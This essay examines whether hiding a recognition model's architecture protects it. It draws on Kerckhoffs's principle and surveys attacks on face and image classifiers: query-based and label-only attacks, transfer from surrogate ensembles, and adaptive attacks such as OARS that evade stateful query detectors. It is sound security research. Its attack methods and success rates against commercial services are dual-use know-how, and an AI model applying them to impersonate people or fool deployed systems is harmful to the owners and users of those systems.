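# Secrecy of Architecture Details as a Defence for Machine Learning Models

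## What can a recognition system keep secret, and what is a good secret?

A recognition model is a program that has learned from examples to label inputs, such as a photograph of a face or a file that may contain malware. Many companies keep the workings of their models secret, partly to protect an investment and partly because they expect an attacker who does not know the design to have a harder time fooling the model. They often withhold the architecture, which consists of the neural network's layers and their types, sizes and connections. They may also withhold smaller details, such as the size of image the network accepts. Engineers call reliance on this kind of secrecy "security through obscurity", and most of them distrust it. The distrust comes from cryptography, where it is well over a century old, and applying it to models requires care because they differ from ciphers.

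### From photograph to answer

In a face recognition system that opens an office door for employees, a camera takes a picture. A first program, the detector, finds the face, cuts out a rectangle around it and usually rotates it so that the eyes are level. The owner could keep secret which detector the system uses and how much margin the detector leaves around the face.

The software then scales the cut-out to the network's input size, a fixed width and height in pixels (often a square of one or two hundred pixels a side). There are several ways to shrink a picture, each blending neighbouring pixels differently, so the owner can hide both the size and the method.

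Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The architecture determines which sums the network computes, and training sets the weights. Two companies that train the same architecture on different faces can end up with quite different weights. At this stage, the owner could hide the architecture, the weights, the training data, or all three.

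What comes out is a feature vector, also called an embedding: a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that training has arranged so that two photographs of one person give similar lists. The feature dimension is the length of the list. When an employee enrols, the system stores such a vector as that person's template. At the door it computes a fresh vector *a*, compares it with the template *b*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them,

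$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

and opens if *s* reaches a threshold *t*. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers and locks out more employees. The owner could hide the dimension, the measure of similarity, the templates and the threshold. Last comes the answer, which may be just a door that opens or stays shut, though some services also return the score or the name of the best match. How much of this to release is again the owner's choice.

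Some systems classify features instead of comparing templates. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of roughly the first decade of attacks on machine learning, describes the vision system of a humanoid robot called iCub. The system passes a feature vector from the next-to-last layer of a deep network to a separate classifier, which assigns it to one of 28 kinds of object. The researchers altered a picture of a laundry detergent until the robot classified it as a cup. They also tried a defence that rejected any picture whose features lay far from those of the training pictures, but it worked only against small alterations. Larger ones made the features indistinguishable from those of a real cup, although the picture still looked nothing like one.

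If an attacker can move an input's feature vector to where a cup's would be, no classifier placed after it can distinguish the input from a cup, so keeping the classifier secret hardly matters. An owner who hides the last stage but uses a well-known network for the rest has therefore hidden the less important part.

### What an attacker can know

The altered detergent is an adversarial example, an input changed, usually slightly, so that a model misreads it. The usual way to make one is to treat it as an optimisation problem. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score the model gives to class *k* on input *x*, and let *k* be the correct class. The attacker looks for an altered input *x′* that maximises

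$$\max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \leq d_{\max},$$

where *d* measures how far the altered picture has moved from the original. Once the difference is positive, some wrong class outscores the right one. To get there the attacker uses the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the difference fastest, and takes many small steps. Computing that gradient takes the architecture and the weights. This is the point at which secrecy looks as if it ought to help.

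Biggio and Roli classify attackers by which of four things they know: the training data *D*, the features *X*, the learning algorithm *f* and the trained weights *w*. Their features are the measurements a model takes as input, such as the pixels of an image, not the feature vector it computes later. A neural network's architecture counts as part of the learning algorithm. Their white-box, grey-box and black-box categories are still in common use.

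| Attacker | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known |
| Grey-box, surrogate data | similar data | known | known | estimated |
| Grey-box, surrogate learner | similar data | known | guessed | estimated |
| Black-box | similar data | partly known | guessed | estimated |

An attacker who doesn't have the target's weights can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, on data like the owner's. The attacker may also send some of this data to the target and record the answers to use in training. Each input sent this way is a query. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can compute its gradients, make adversarial examples against it, and then try those examples on the target. Examples that also work on the target are said to transfer. Biggio and Roli trace the first demonstration to their own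 work with colleagues in 2013, in which a surrogate trained with the same algorithm as the target, but on different data, produced attacks that transferred with high probability. Other researchers later did the same with deep networks.

The second row of the table applies to an owner who publishes the architecture but hides the weights, and the third applies to one who hides both. The value of keeping the architecture secret is the difference between those two rows, which may be large or nearly zero depending on how well attacks transfer between different architectures.

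The attacker in the last row knows more than the row's name suggests. Some researchers had claimed attacks that needed no substantial knowledge of the target, but Biggio and Roli object that every attacker knows something. An attacker knows what the system is for, and hence what sort of data trained it, and must also have some idea which changes can matter. For instance, adding code that never runs will not affect a malware detector that watches how programs behave. An attacker therefore has to find out whether the detector watches programs run or reads their files, which makes this a secret of some substance. An image model has no equivalent secret, since everyone knows that it starts from pixels.

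White-box attacks are useful for measuring the worst case, in which the attacker knows everything about the system. Few real attackers know that much, and those who know less should not do more damage.

Biggio and Roli are lukewarm about defences that rely on hiding information. These include collecting training data at unpredictable times and places, building classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, denying access to the real classifier or its data, and adding randomness to the output so that an attacker learns less from each query. They considered it an open question whether randomness makes a good surrogate harder to train. They are firmer about gradient masking, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. Attackers easily got round it by training a surrogate with a smoother response and using the surrogate's gradient.

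The survey also describes a detector for malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov built and attacked themselves in 2013. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the detector was robust because a complicated non-linear transformation hid its true features. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and the detector was non-linear. Biggio and colleagues then wrote an attack that followed the gradient of non-linear models, and Šrndić and Laskov used it the next year to show that detectors of this kind were vulnerable. Nothing had leaked in the meantime. The detector had looked safe because the first attack was unsuited to it, which is a risk with any defence that relies on being hard to understand.

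### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second, now famous, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be one that "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands" (translation reprinted in Gantmann and Akhawe, *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*). In modern wording, a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A key here is a secret drawn at random from a very large set, which its users can replace if it leaks.

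Kerckhoffs accepted the need for a secret key but objected to relying on the secrecy of a system's material part, meaning its tables, codebooks and machines. If many officers carried these, any engagement that one of them fought in could expose the system, even without treason. An army could therefore entrust such a system only to its commanders-in-chief. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

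Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed the same idea mathematically in 1949. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", and gives two answers to the objection that real enemies often do not. The first is that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system. The second is that if a codebreaker does not know which of three types of cipher produced a message, the theory can count the type as one more part of the key, with three possible values. On this view, a secret design is a kind of key, and usually a very short one.

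Computer security adopted the principle as "open design". Saltzer and Schroeder write in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that "the design should not be secret" and that protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard.

These texts give three reasons not to rely on keeping a design secret. First, designs leak because many people and machines have to hold them. Saltzer and Schroeder call it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. Second, designs are hard to replace. Kerckhoffs observed that the commanders of an army in the field cannot change their conventions whenever they like, and a company that has shipped a product is in much the same position. Third, designs improve when outsiders examine them. Saltzer and Schroeder want many reviewers to be able to examine a mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users to be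 able to check it before relying on it. Kerckhoffs makes the related point that officers who have learned to break ciphers will stop making the mistakes that compromise good ones.

Under this principle, a system must remain secure even if its design is published, but its owner may still choose to keep the design secret. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one should be reviewed more closely, though the violation may turn out to be unimportant.

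### Three tests of a secret

If a hidden design is a short key, we can judge it as we would any other key, by how many possible values it has, how easily an attacker can check a guess, and how easily the owner can change it after a leak.

The number of values a secret can take is easiest to measure in bits. A secret with *N* equally likely values holds $\log_2 N$ bits, so an input size that could be any of eight equally common sizes holds 3 bits. It holds fewer if some sizes are more common than others. If one size accounts for half of all systems and the other seven share the rest equally, the formula for unequal probabilities, $H = -\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, gives about 2.4 bits, and an attacker who guesses the most common size is right half the time. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits. Shannon called that a small key, but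 a machine trying a million keys a second would need trillions of years to try them all.

Yet people solve such ciphers with a pencil. The number of possible values sets only an upper limit on the attacker's work. The actual work depends on how hard it is to check a guess, which depends partly on how long each trial takes. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possible values. Someone typing a guess at a terminal every ten seconds would need more than seven weeks to try them all, while a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second.

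How good a secret is depends mostly on whether an attacker can check parts of it separately. Shannon calculates that 88 tests are enough to find one key among 26! if each test rules out half of the remaining keys. He considered the possibility of solving a key "bit by bit" the crucial weakness of most ciphers, and hidden designs share it. Suppose a system uses one of eight input sizes, one of four feature dimensions and one of fifty architectures. That makes 1,600 combinations, or just under 11 bits, but an attacker who can confirm each part separately needs at most 8 + 4 + 50 = 62 guesses. Where attacks based on a wrong guess transfer well, the attacker doesn't need to find the right one.

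As part of his third requirement, Kerckhoffs said that correspondents must be able to replace their key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget this clause, though the more famous rule that only the key need be secret depends on it, because confining secrecy to the key helps little if a leaked key can't be replaced. Some parts of a face recognition system are much easier to change than others. An owner can alter the threshold in a minute, but errors of one kind or the other will increase. A new architecture requires training a new network. Since the vectors of two separately trained networks are not normally comparable, the owner must also recompute every template from stored photographs or ask every user to enrol again. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential, but he warned that it was a deceptive advantage in practice, which nobody should expect to exercise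 reliably through the accidents of a long campaign.

These tests are much better at showing that a secret is weak than at showing that one is strong. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that attackers defeat many protections indirectly, by finding a mistake in the implementation or waiting for the hardware to fail, and that nobody can reliably estimate how long this takes. If an employee has described a design in a conference talk, it is no safer with a million possible values than with ten.

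### Why a classifier is not a cipher

In Shannon's diagram of a secrecy system, the enemy sees only what passes between the sender and the receiver. A recognition system's owner has to let strangers use it directly, because it must distinguish them from employees. A stranger can therefore choose which face to present and see what happens.

Each answer carries some information about what produced it. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among 28 labels carries at most 4.8 bits. A similarity score with several decimals can carry more. In the example above, eleven yes-or-no answers could in principle single out one design among 1,600, if the attacker found inputs on which the candidate designs disagree. Real attacks are far less efficient, but they have plenty of answers to work with. Biggio and Roli mention attacks that recover users' face and fingerprint templates by hill climbing,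 in which the attacker changes the input a little, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. An owner can slow this down by returning fewer details or limiting the number of queries, but the system has to return something.

A system can answer queries from strangers and still keep a secret. Modern ciphers withstand an opponent who picks messages and sees them enciphered, because their output looks random to anyone without the key. A classifier's output cannot look random, because the system is only useful if its answers are correct and nearly the same for two photographs of the same person. A surrogate model learns that regularity. It does not have to be accurate to help an attacker, whereas decrypting a good modern cipher with a key that is wrong in a single bit yields gibberish.

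If the weights are treated as the key and everything else as the design, the key is long enough, but the owner does not draw it at random. Ten million weights of sixteen bits each come to 160 million bits, though an attacker needs far less than the full list because many different settings behave almost alike. Training finds the weights from data that others can often approximate, and replacing them requires another round of training. Some researchers have therefore tried to give classifiers a separate random key.

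## How do unknown weights change an attack on a classifier?

An attacker who lacks a model's weights cannot compute its gradient, so they do not know which way to change an input. This handicap is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

### The price of a wrong direction

The inputs whose sum exactly equals the threshold form a flat boundary, and the weights, taken together as a vector *w*, point straight across it. Suppose an input lies at distance *d* from the boundary. An attacker who knows *w* heads directly for the boundary and needs a change of size *d*. An attacker whose direction is off by an angle θ gets only cos θ closer for each unit of change, and so needs a change of size

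$$r = \frac{d}{\cos\theta}.$$

At 60 degrees that is 2*d*, and at a little over 84 degrees it is 10*d*.

A random guess does much worse, because in a space with many dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given one. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, prove that when a random direction in *n* dimensions is projected onto a subspace of *k* dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the direction and its projection averages *k*/*n*. A single guessed direction has *k* = 1, and a colour image of 224×224 pixels has *n* = 150,528 values. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine is therefore 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, so the attacker needs a change of about 388*d*. If the guess points away from the boundary, the attacker can reverse it.

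Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and *d* is 1. The best possible change then alters each value by about 1/388, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The random guess needs a change of 388, the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one, so it would push some pixel values outside the allowed range. But an attacker who improves the angle from 89.9 degrees to 84 reduces the required change from 388*d* to about 10*d*. Not knowing the weights therefore means an attack needs a larger change, but it does not rule the attack out, and the protection lasts only while the attacker's angle stays very close to 90 degrees.

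Some of the improvement requires no queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared starting directions on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. When they used random noise as the direction, they had to change some pixel values by 0.36 of the pixel range on average before the label changed. The average fell to 0.08 when they drew the direction from the picture's own frequency statistics (how much coarse and fine detail it contains). So part of what an attacker would learn from the weights is general knowledge about images, which no owner can hide.

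### What queries reveal about a linear classifier

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a nearly optimal change. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags, such as a spam message, and one that it lets through. Each query tells the attacker only whether the classifier flags the input. Some changes spoil the message more than others, and the optimal change gets it through while spoiling it least.

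When the features are continuous numbers, the attacker changes the flagged input one feature at a time until it matches the harmless one. When the classifier's answer flips, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts this feature by repeated halving until the input sits almost exactly on the boundary, then moves each of the other features by itself and notes how far it has to go before the answer flips again. A feature that flips the answer after a short move has a large weight, so these distances reveal the weights relative to one another. Lowd and Meek prove that this lets the attacker evade the classifier with a change within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. That number can still be large. At 20 queries per weight, a linear classifier for 224×224 colour images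 would take about three million.

Spam filters usually work with yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, which an attacker can't adjust gradually to approach the boundary. For such a filter, Lowd and Meek show that it is NP-complete even to decide whether a given feature can ever affect the answer, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works in every case. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without working out the weights. The attacker treats a harmless message as a heavily edited version of the spam, then undoes unnecessary edits and looks for single edits that can replace two others, until neither step helps any more.

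Lowd and Meek tested this attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, of which the simulated spammer knew only a list of English words. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 and 10,000 queries. The median disguised message needed at most 17% more changes than the optimum, and the worst needed 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the spammer never found a word that changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek expect that starting with a different pair of messages would usually fix this.

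*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the approach to a family of classifiers with curved boundaries. Reconstructing the whole boundary of such a classifier can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding an input that evades the classifier with close to the smallest possible change need not take that many, so a classifier can be easy to evade even when copying it is infeasible.

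### Attacks that read the scores

The boundary of a deep network is curved too, but it is nearly flat over a short distance, where the gradient takes the place of *w*. If the system returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences, slightly raising and then lowering one number of the input and comparing the two scores. Hayes (2018) points out in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples* that this takes two queries for every number. A 224×224 colour image therefore requires 301,056 queries for a single gradient, and an attack takes many steps.

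It is much cheaper to change all the numbers at once. The attacker adds a faint random pattern Δ to the whole image, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the scores. With *m* patterns, the estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x+\delta\Delta_i)-f(x-\delta\Delta_i)}{2\delta}\,\Delta_i,$$

where δ is a small number. Patterns that line up well with the gradient change the score most and so count for most in the sum.

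The rule from Kim and colleagues measures how good this estimate is. Random patterns are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the estimate is close to the projection of the true gradient onto *m* dimensions, and its squared cosine averages about *m*/*n*. A hundred patterns, which take 200 queries, raise the typical cosine from 1/388 to about 1/39. The angle is still more than 88 degrees, but the distance needed to cross a flat boundary falls from 388*d* to 39*d*.

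Real attacks do better than this because they estimate the gradient afresh after each step. Hayes attacked 1,000 images of 299×299 pixels, allowing each number to change by at most 5% of the pixel range. The attacks had the demanding goal of making the network choose the class that it had originally scored lowest. Every attack that used pairs of queries, as in the formula, succeeded, with medians of roughly 14,000 to 20,000 queries. Estimating a single gradient by finite differences would have taken 536,406 queries. A version that measured each pattern in only one direction needed about 10,000 queries at the best setting of δ, but failed nine times out of ten at the worst.

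### Attacks that read only the label

An attacker who sees only the label, without scores, can still tell which side of the boundary an input lies on. The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies. It moves this picture towards the original in small random steps and keeps only the steps that leave the label wrong.

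HopSkipJump, a later attack described by Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, estimates which direction to move instead of moving at random. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the altered picture and the original. They then send the model many random variations of that point and note which ones it misclassifies. The difference between the average of those and the average of the rest points roughly across the boundary, so the attacker takes a step in that direction and repeats the process.

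Attacks of this type often take up to tens of thousands of queries, according to Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Newer attacks need fewer because they search fewer directions. RayS only considers changes that raise or lower each number in the input by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. It flips the signs in one block of the list at a time and keeps the flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this search approaches the signs of the true gradient. They also cite earlier experiments in which getting only the signs of the largest 20 to 30% of the gradient's entries right was enough to fool models more than 70% of the time.

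Their own attack, DPAttack, begins with the direction drawn from the picture's frequency statistics and flips whole runs of identical signs. This leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 runs to search instead of 150,528 separate signs. The table shows how many of 200 test pictures each attack got ResNet-50 to mislabel within a given number of queries, without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of the pixel range. ADBA refines RayS.

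| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51% | 71% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues note that attacks which estimate a gradient from labels, as HopSkipJump does, struggle when the limit applies to each number separately. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents another label-only method, which used queries more efficiently than 13 earlier methods, and a variant that saves more queries by using information from surrogate models.

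Liu and colleagues also tried DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services. With the same 5% limit, it changed the labels of all test pictures on Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, 90% on Baidu's service and 75% on Tencent's. It needed about 20 queries per picture on average. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is much easier to achieve than making a system recognise a stranger as a particular employee.

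Kim and colleagues attempted impersonation on Amazon's CompareFaces service, which returns a score for how well two faces match. They used the service to compare the target person's photograph with each of 100 synthetic faces they had prepared. The scores locate the target's feature vector well enough for a face generator to produce a new face, for instance one of the opposite sex, that the service matches to the target. In their main test, up to 93.87% of these faces passed at the default threshold of 0.8, and up to 13.7% passed at 0.99, the threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. When they used only their own face model and no scores from Amazon, at most 48% passed at the default threshold with one set of photographs, and almost none with another.

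The 100 queries do not include the preparation, in which the attacker has to compare the synthetic faces with one another. This takes up to 10,000 scores, but the attacker can reuse the result for every later target. The attack also produces a new face rather than a slightly altered photograph, so it would not help someone whose own face has to remain recognisable to a guard.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

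Some defences leave the weights unchanged and add a step that makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring the effect of such a step by the model's obscurity to an attack. They define this as the model's true error rate on the worst permitted changes to its inputs, minus its error rate under that attack. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack misses.

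They took five published defences, repeated a test like the original one, and then applied an attack chosen to get round the defence.

| Defence | Accuracy, original kind of test | Accuracy, new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | 15% | 0% | random patterns, no gradient |
| PixelDefend, which repaints the input to look more like training pictures | 75% | 10% | random patterns, no gradient |
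| Denoising network in front of the classifier | 75% | 0% | gradient of the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | 1% | gradient averaged over the random choices |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 51% | random patterns, no gradient |

An attack that uses no gradient defeated only JPEG compression and PixelDefend. JPEG compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, and PixelDefend runs such a long computation that the gradient fades to nothing. The attack avoids both problems by sending random patterns through the whole system and reading the scores. The original tests of the denoiser and the random resizing used stand-ins for the complete system, namely the network without its denoiser and a fixed sample of 21 ways to resize and pad. An ordinary gradient attack on the complete system defeated both defences. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial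 examples, remained effective, and the attack without gradients did slightly worse against it than the gradient attack had.

The denoiser had won a competition in 2017 against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defence they faced. Secrecy can evidently help against attackers who can neither inspect the system nor query it. If attackers can query it, the random patterns would work as well on a secret defence as on a published one, but the attack would take many queries. Uesato and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds of 8,192 patterns per picture, though many attacks finished in under ten rounds. This took so much computation that they tested PixelDefend on only 100 pictures. The owner of a real service would have a good chance of noticing that much traffic.

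### How owners can limit what queries reveal

An owner can defend a classifier by returning less detailed answers. Kim and colleagues concede that returning only "accept" or "reject" would be a straightforward defence against their attack, but they think it may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions, which companies usually satisfy with confidence scores. Adding noise to the scores lowers the attacker's success rate but may also lower the system's accuracy. For image labelling, the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that hiding the scores now achieves little, since their attack used only labels, with 20 queries per picture.

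Rate limits slow down only the attacks that need many queries. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) gives the limits of several face recognition services. Microsoft's Azure Face allowed 20 calls a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid ones, Face++ started at about 3 a second, and Amazon Rekognition allowed 25 to 100 a second for most image calls. An attack of 20,000 queries would take about 17 hours at 20 a minute and 33 minutes at 10 a second. An attack of 20 queries would take one minute at the slower rate and two seconds at the faster one. The price is not much of an obstacle either. *From Head to Tail* (2025) puts it at $0.001 or more per call, so 20,000 queries would cost $20 or more.

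An office door can have a much stricter limit. An intruder has to stand in front of the camera for every attempt, and the owner can lock the door after five failures.

Owners can also try to detect an attack from its queries, because an attacker sends many nearly identical pictures and most customers do not. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach with a detector that stored each account's queries and banned the account if a new query was too similar to earlier ones. An attacker can get round this by opening more accounts. Feng and colleagues needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average, depending on the attack.

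A later detector, Blacklight, closes this gap by comparing queries across all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, turns short segments of the picture into a fingerprint, and rejects any query whose fingerprint overlaps too much with a stored one. In Feng and colleagues' tests, none of six standard attacks succeeded against it. Liu and colleagues found that it detected HopSkipJump after nine queries on average.

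But Feng and colleagues built an adaptive attack, OARS, that uses the detector's rejections to find out how similar two queries can be without being rejected. The attacker uses binary search to adjust the spread of the random variations until the detector rejects only a tolerable share of them. They then run the usual attack with that spread and replace any query that the detector still rejects. An attacker can therefore find the similarity threshold, a secret part of the design, in much the same way as Lowd and Meek's spammer finds a boundary.

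Adapting the attacks made them much more successful. Two were tested on whether they could produce a particular wrong label from a network trained on the ImageNet picture collection and protected by Blacklight. The success rate of NES, a score-based attack, rose from zero to 100%, with an average of 10,551 queries, and that of HopSkipJump rose from zero to 50%, with an average of 27,620. SurFree, a label-only attack that accepts any wrong label, reached 93% with about 1,000 queries. Each of the four detectors in the study failed at least 99% of the time against at least one adaptive attack, and the extra queries added at most about $18 to the cost of an adversarial example.

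When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the share of ordinary pictures wrongly rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. They also considered a detector that returns random labels instead of rejecting queries. An attacker could probably recognise such answers from their distribution. Worse, a random wrong label for an unaltered picture would be the misclassification that the attacker wanted. Liu and colleagues later got past Blacklight just by adding noise to DPAttack's queries. Blacklight detected none of their attacks, and 43% succeeded within 100 queries.

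Lee and colleagues responded in 2026 with a detector that also tracks how the scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the score of the previous one, which leaves a pattern. The frames of a surveillance video resemble one another, so a similarity check may mistake them for an attack, but they are not chosen in this way. The detector can therefore use a loose similarity check and then use the scores to rule out harmless sequences. It also compares secret, randomly chosen parts of each picture, so that attackers cannot tailor their queries to them. In tests with four standard attacks, it reached a detection rate of 1.00 with a false alarm rate of at most 0.06. It also withstood OARS.

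A false alarm rate of 6% would still be a nuisance on a service with many customers. Because OARS adapts only to the similarity check, a defence's success against it is little evidence that the defence would stop attackers who also disguise the pattern in their scores. The attack by Kim and colleagues has no such pattern to disguise, since the attacker chooses all 100 comparisons before seeing any scores.

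## How much does an attacker gain from knowing the architecture?

An attacker who wants to avoid sending suspicious queries can make adversarial examples on a surrogate model and hope that they transfer to the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of such examples transfer, depending on the two models, the data and other factors.

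### Why adversarial examples transfer

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes transfer to the training data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label well, but a small change can reverse them. People don't notice these patterns, but training leads a network to use anything that helps it predict the label. Two networks trained separately on similar photographs therefore tend to learn many of the same patterns, and a change that reverses them fools both.

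Researchers slightly altered training pictures so that a ResNet-50 network misclassified them, then relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. Every new label looked wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on these pictures correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, so the faint patterns in the altered pictures must have carried real information. Five other architectures learned from such a collection with varying success. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled networks of that architecture trained on ordinary pictures. Architecture therefore seems to influence which faint patterns a network learns, which would explain why attacks often transfer better between related designs.

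An attack can transfer between two networks even if their weights are not similar. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but represent it differently inside. Any altered input that fools one also fools the other, but a change made directly to one network's internal values usually does not transfer.

An attack transfers when the direction that raises the surrogate's error also raises the target's. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five networks trained on ImageNet and found that the cosines between their gradients were close to zero, but examples made on one network still fooled another 61 to 95% of the time. The changes were large, averaging about 23 of 255 brightness levels, and a cosine close to zero can be much better than a random guess. If the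 surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's, an attacker following it needs a change of 20*d* to cross a flat boundary at distance *d*, compared with about 388*d* for a random direction in a 224×224 colour image.

The same experiment gives little evidence that adversarial examples transfer better between related models. Examples made on VGG-16, an unrelated design, fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, compared with 82% and 79% for those made on its relatives ResNet-152 and ResNet-101. The gap between families is clearer for convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and transformers, which compare patches of the picture with one another, but it depends on the attack. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report that a standard gradient attack transferred poorly between the two, while one that averages gradients over a series of darkened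 copies of the picture, starting from almost black, transferred well.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target's family can look for a change that fools several different surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues did this by averaging the surrogates' outputs and minimising

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,p_i(y^{*}\mid x')\Big)+\lambda\,d(x,x'),$$

where $p_i(y^*\mid x')$ is the probability that surrogate *i* gives to the label the attacker wants, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and λ penalises large changes.

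Averaging helps because it keeps what the surrogates have in common and cancels much of what is peculiar to each. Suppose all gradients are equally long and every pair of models has the same cosine *c*. The average of *m* surrogate gradients then has a cosine of

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,c}}$$

with the gradient of the target. If *c* is 0.05, four surrogates raise the cosine to 0.09 and twenty raise it to 0.16, which reduces the necessary change from 20*d* to about 11*d* and 6*d*. A single relative of the target with a cosine of 0.2 would reduce it to 5*d*. On these made-up but reasonable numbers, knowing the family is worth slightly more than having twenty unrelated surrogates.

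Ensembles made the most difference when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. At most 4% of the examples Liu, Chen and colleagues made with a single surrogate produced that label on another network, compared with 11% to 46% of those made with four surrogates and tested on a fifth network. The researchers also sent examples to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai returned a label close to the intended one for 18% of the ensemble's examples and 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

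Later work made ensembles larger and more efficient. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that the success rate rises predictably with the number of surrogates, although with only a few it depends heavily on which ones the attacker picks. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws a different set of four from 20 public models at every step, which gave 8.5% higher transfer than existing attacks with the same amount of computation. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attacker adjusts the weight of each surrogate according to the target's outputs. With 20 surrogates, this made the target give the wrong label the attacker had chosen after three queries on average.

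### What FACESEC measured

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much each piece of knowledge about a face recognition system helps an attacker. They built systems on five networks: VGGFace, FaceNet, and three versions of ArcFace with different numbers of layers. In the main test, each system had to recognise the same 100 people, and the attacker succeeded if the system gave any wrong name.

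The digital attack changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. The other three could use any colours but only in a limited area: eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or a face mask with a coarse grid of colours. The researchers drew these accessories onto the photographs by computer and did not print them.

The attacker with no knowledge trained the other four networks on different photographs and attacked them as an ensemble. The one who knew only the training set did the same with the target's training photographs. The one who knew only the architecture trained one surrogate with that architecture on different photographs. The attacker with full knowledge also had the target's weights and attacked the target itself. The table gives success rates averaged over the five systems.

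| Attack | No knowledge | Training set | Architecture | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Eyeglass frames | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Stickers | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
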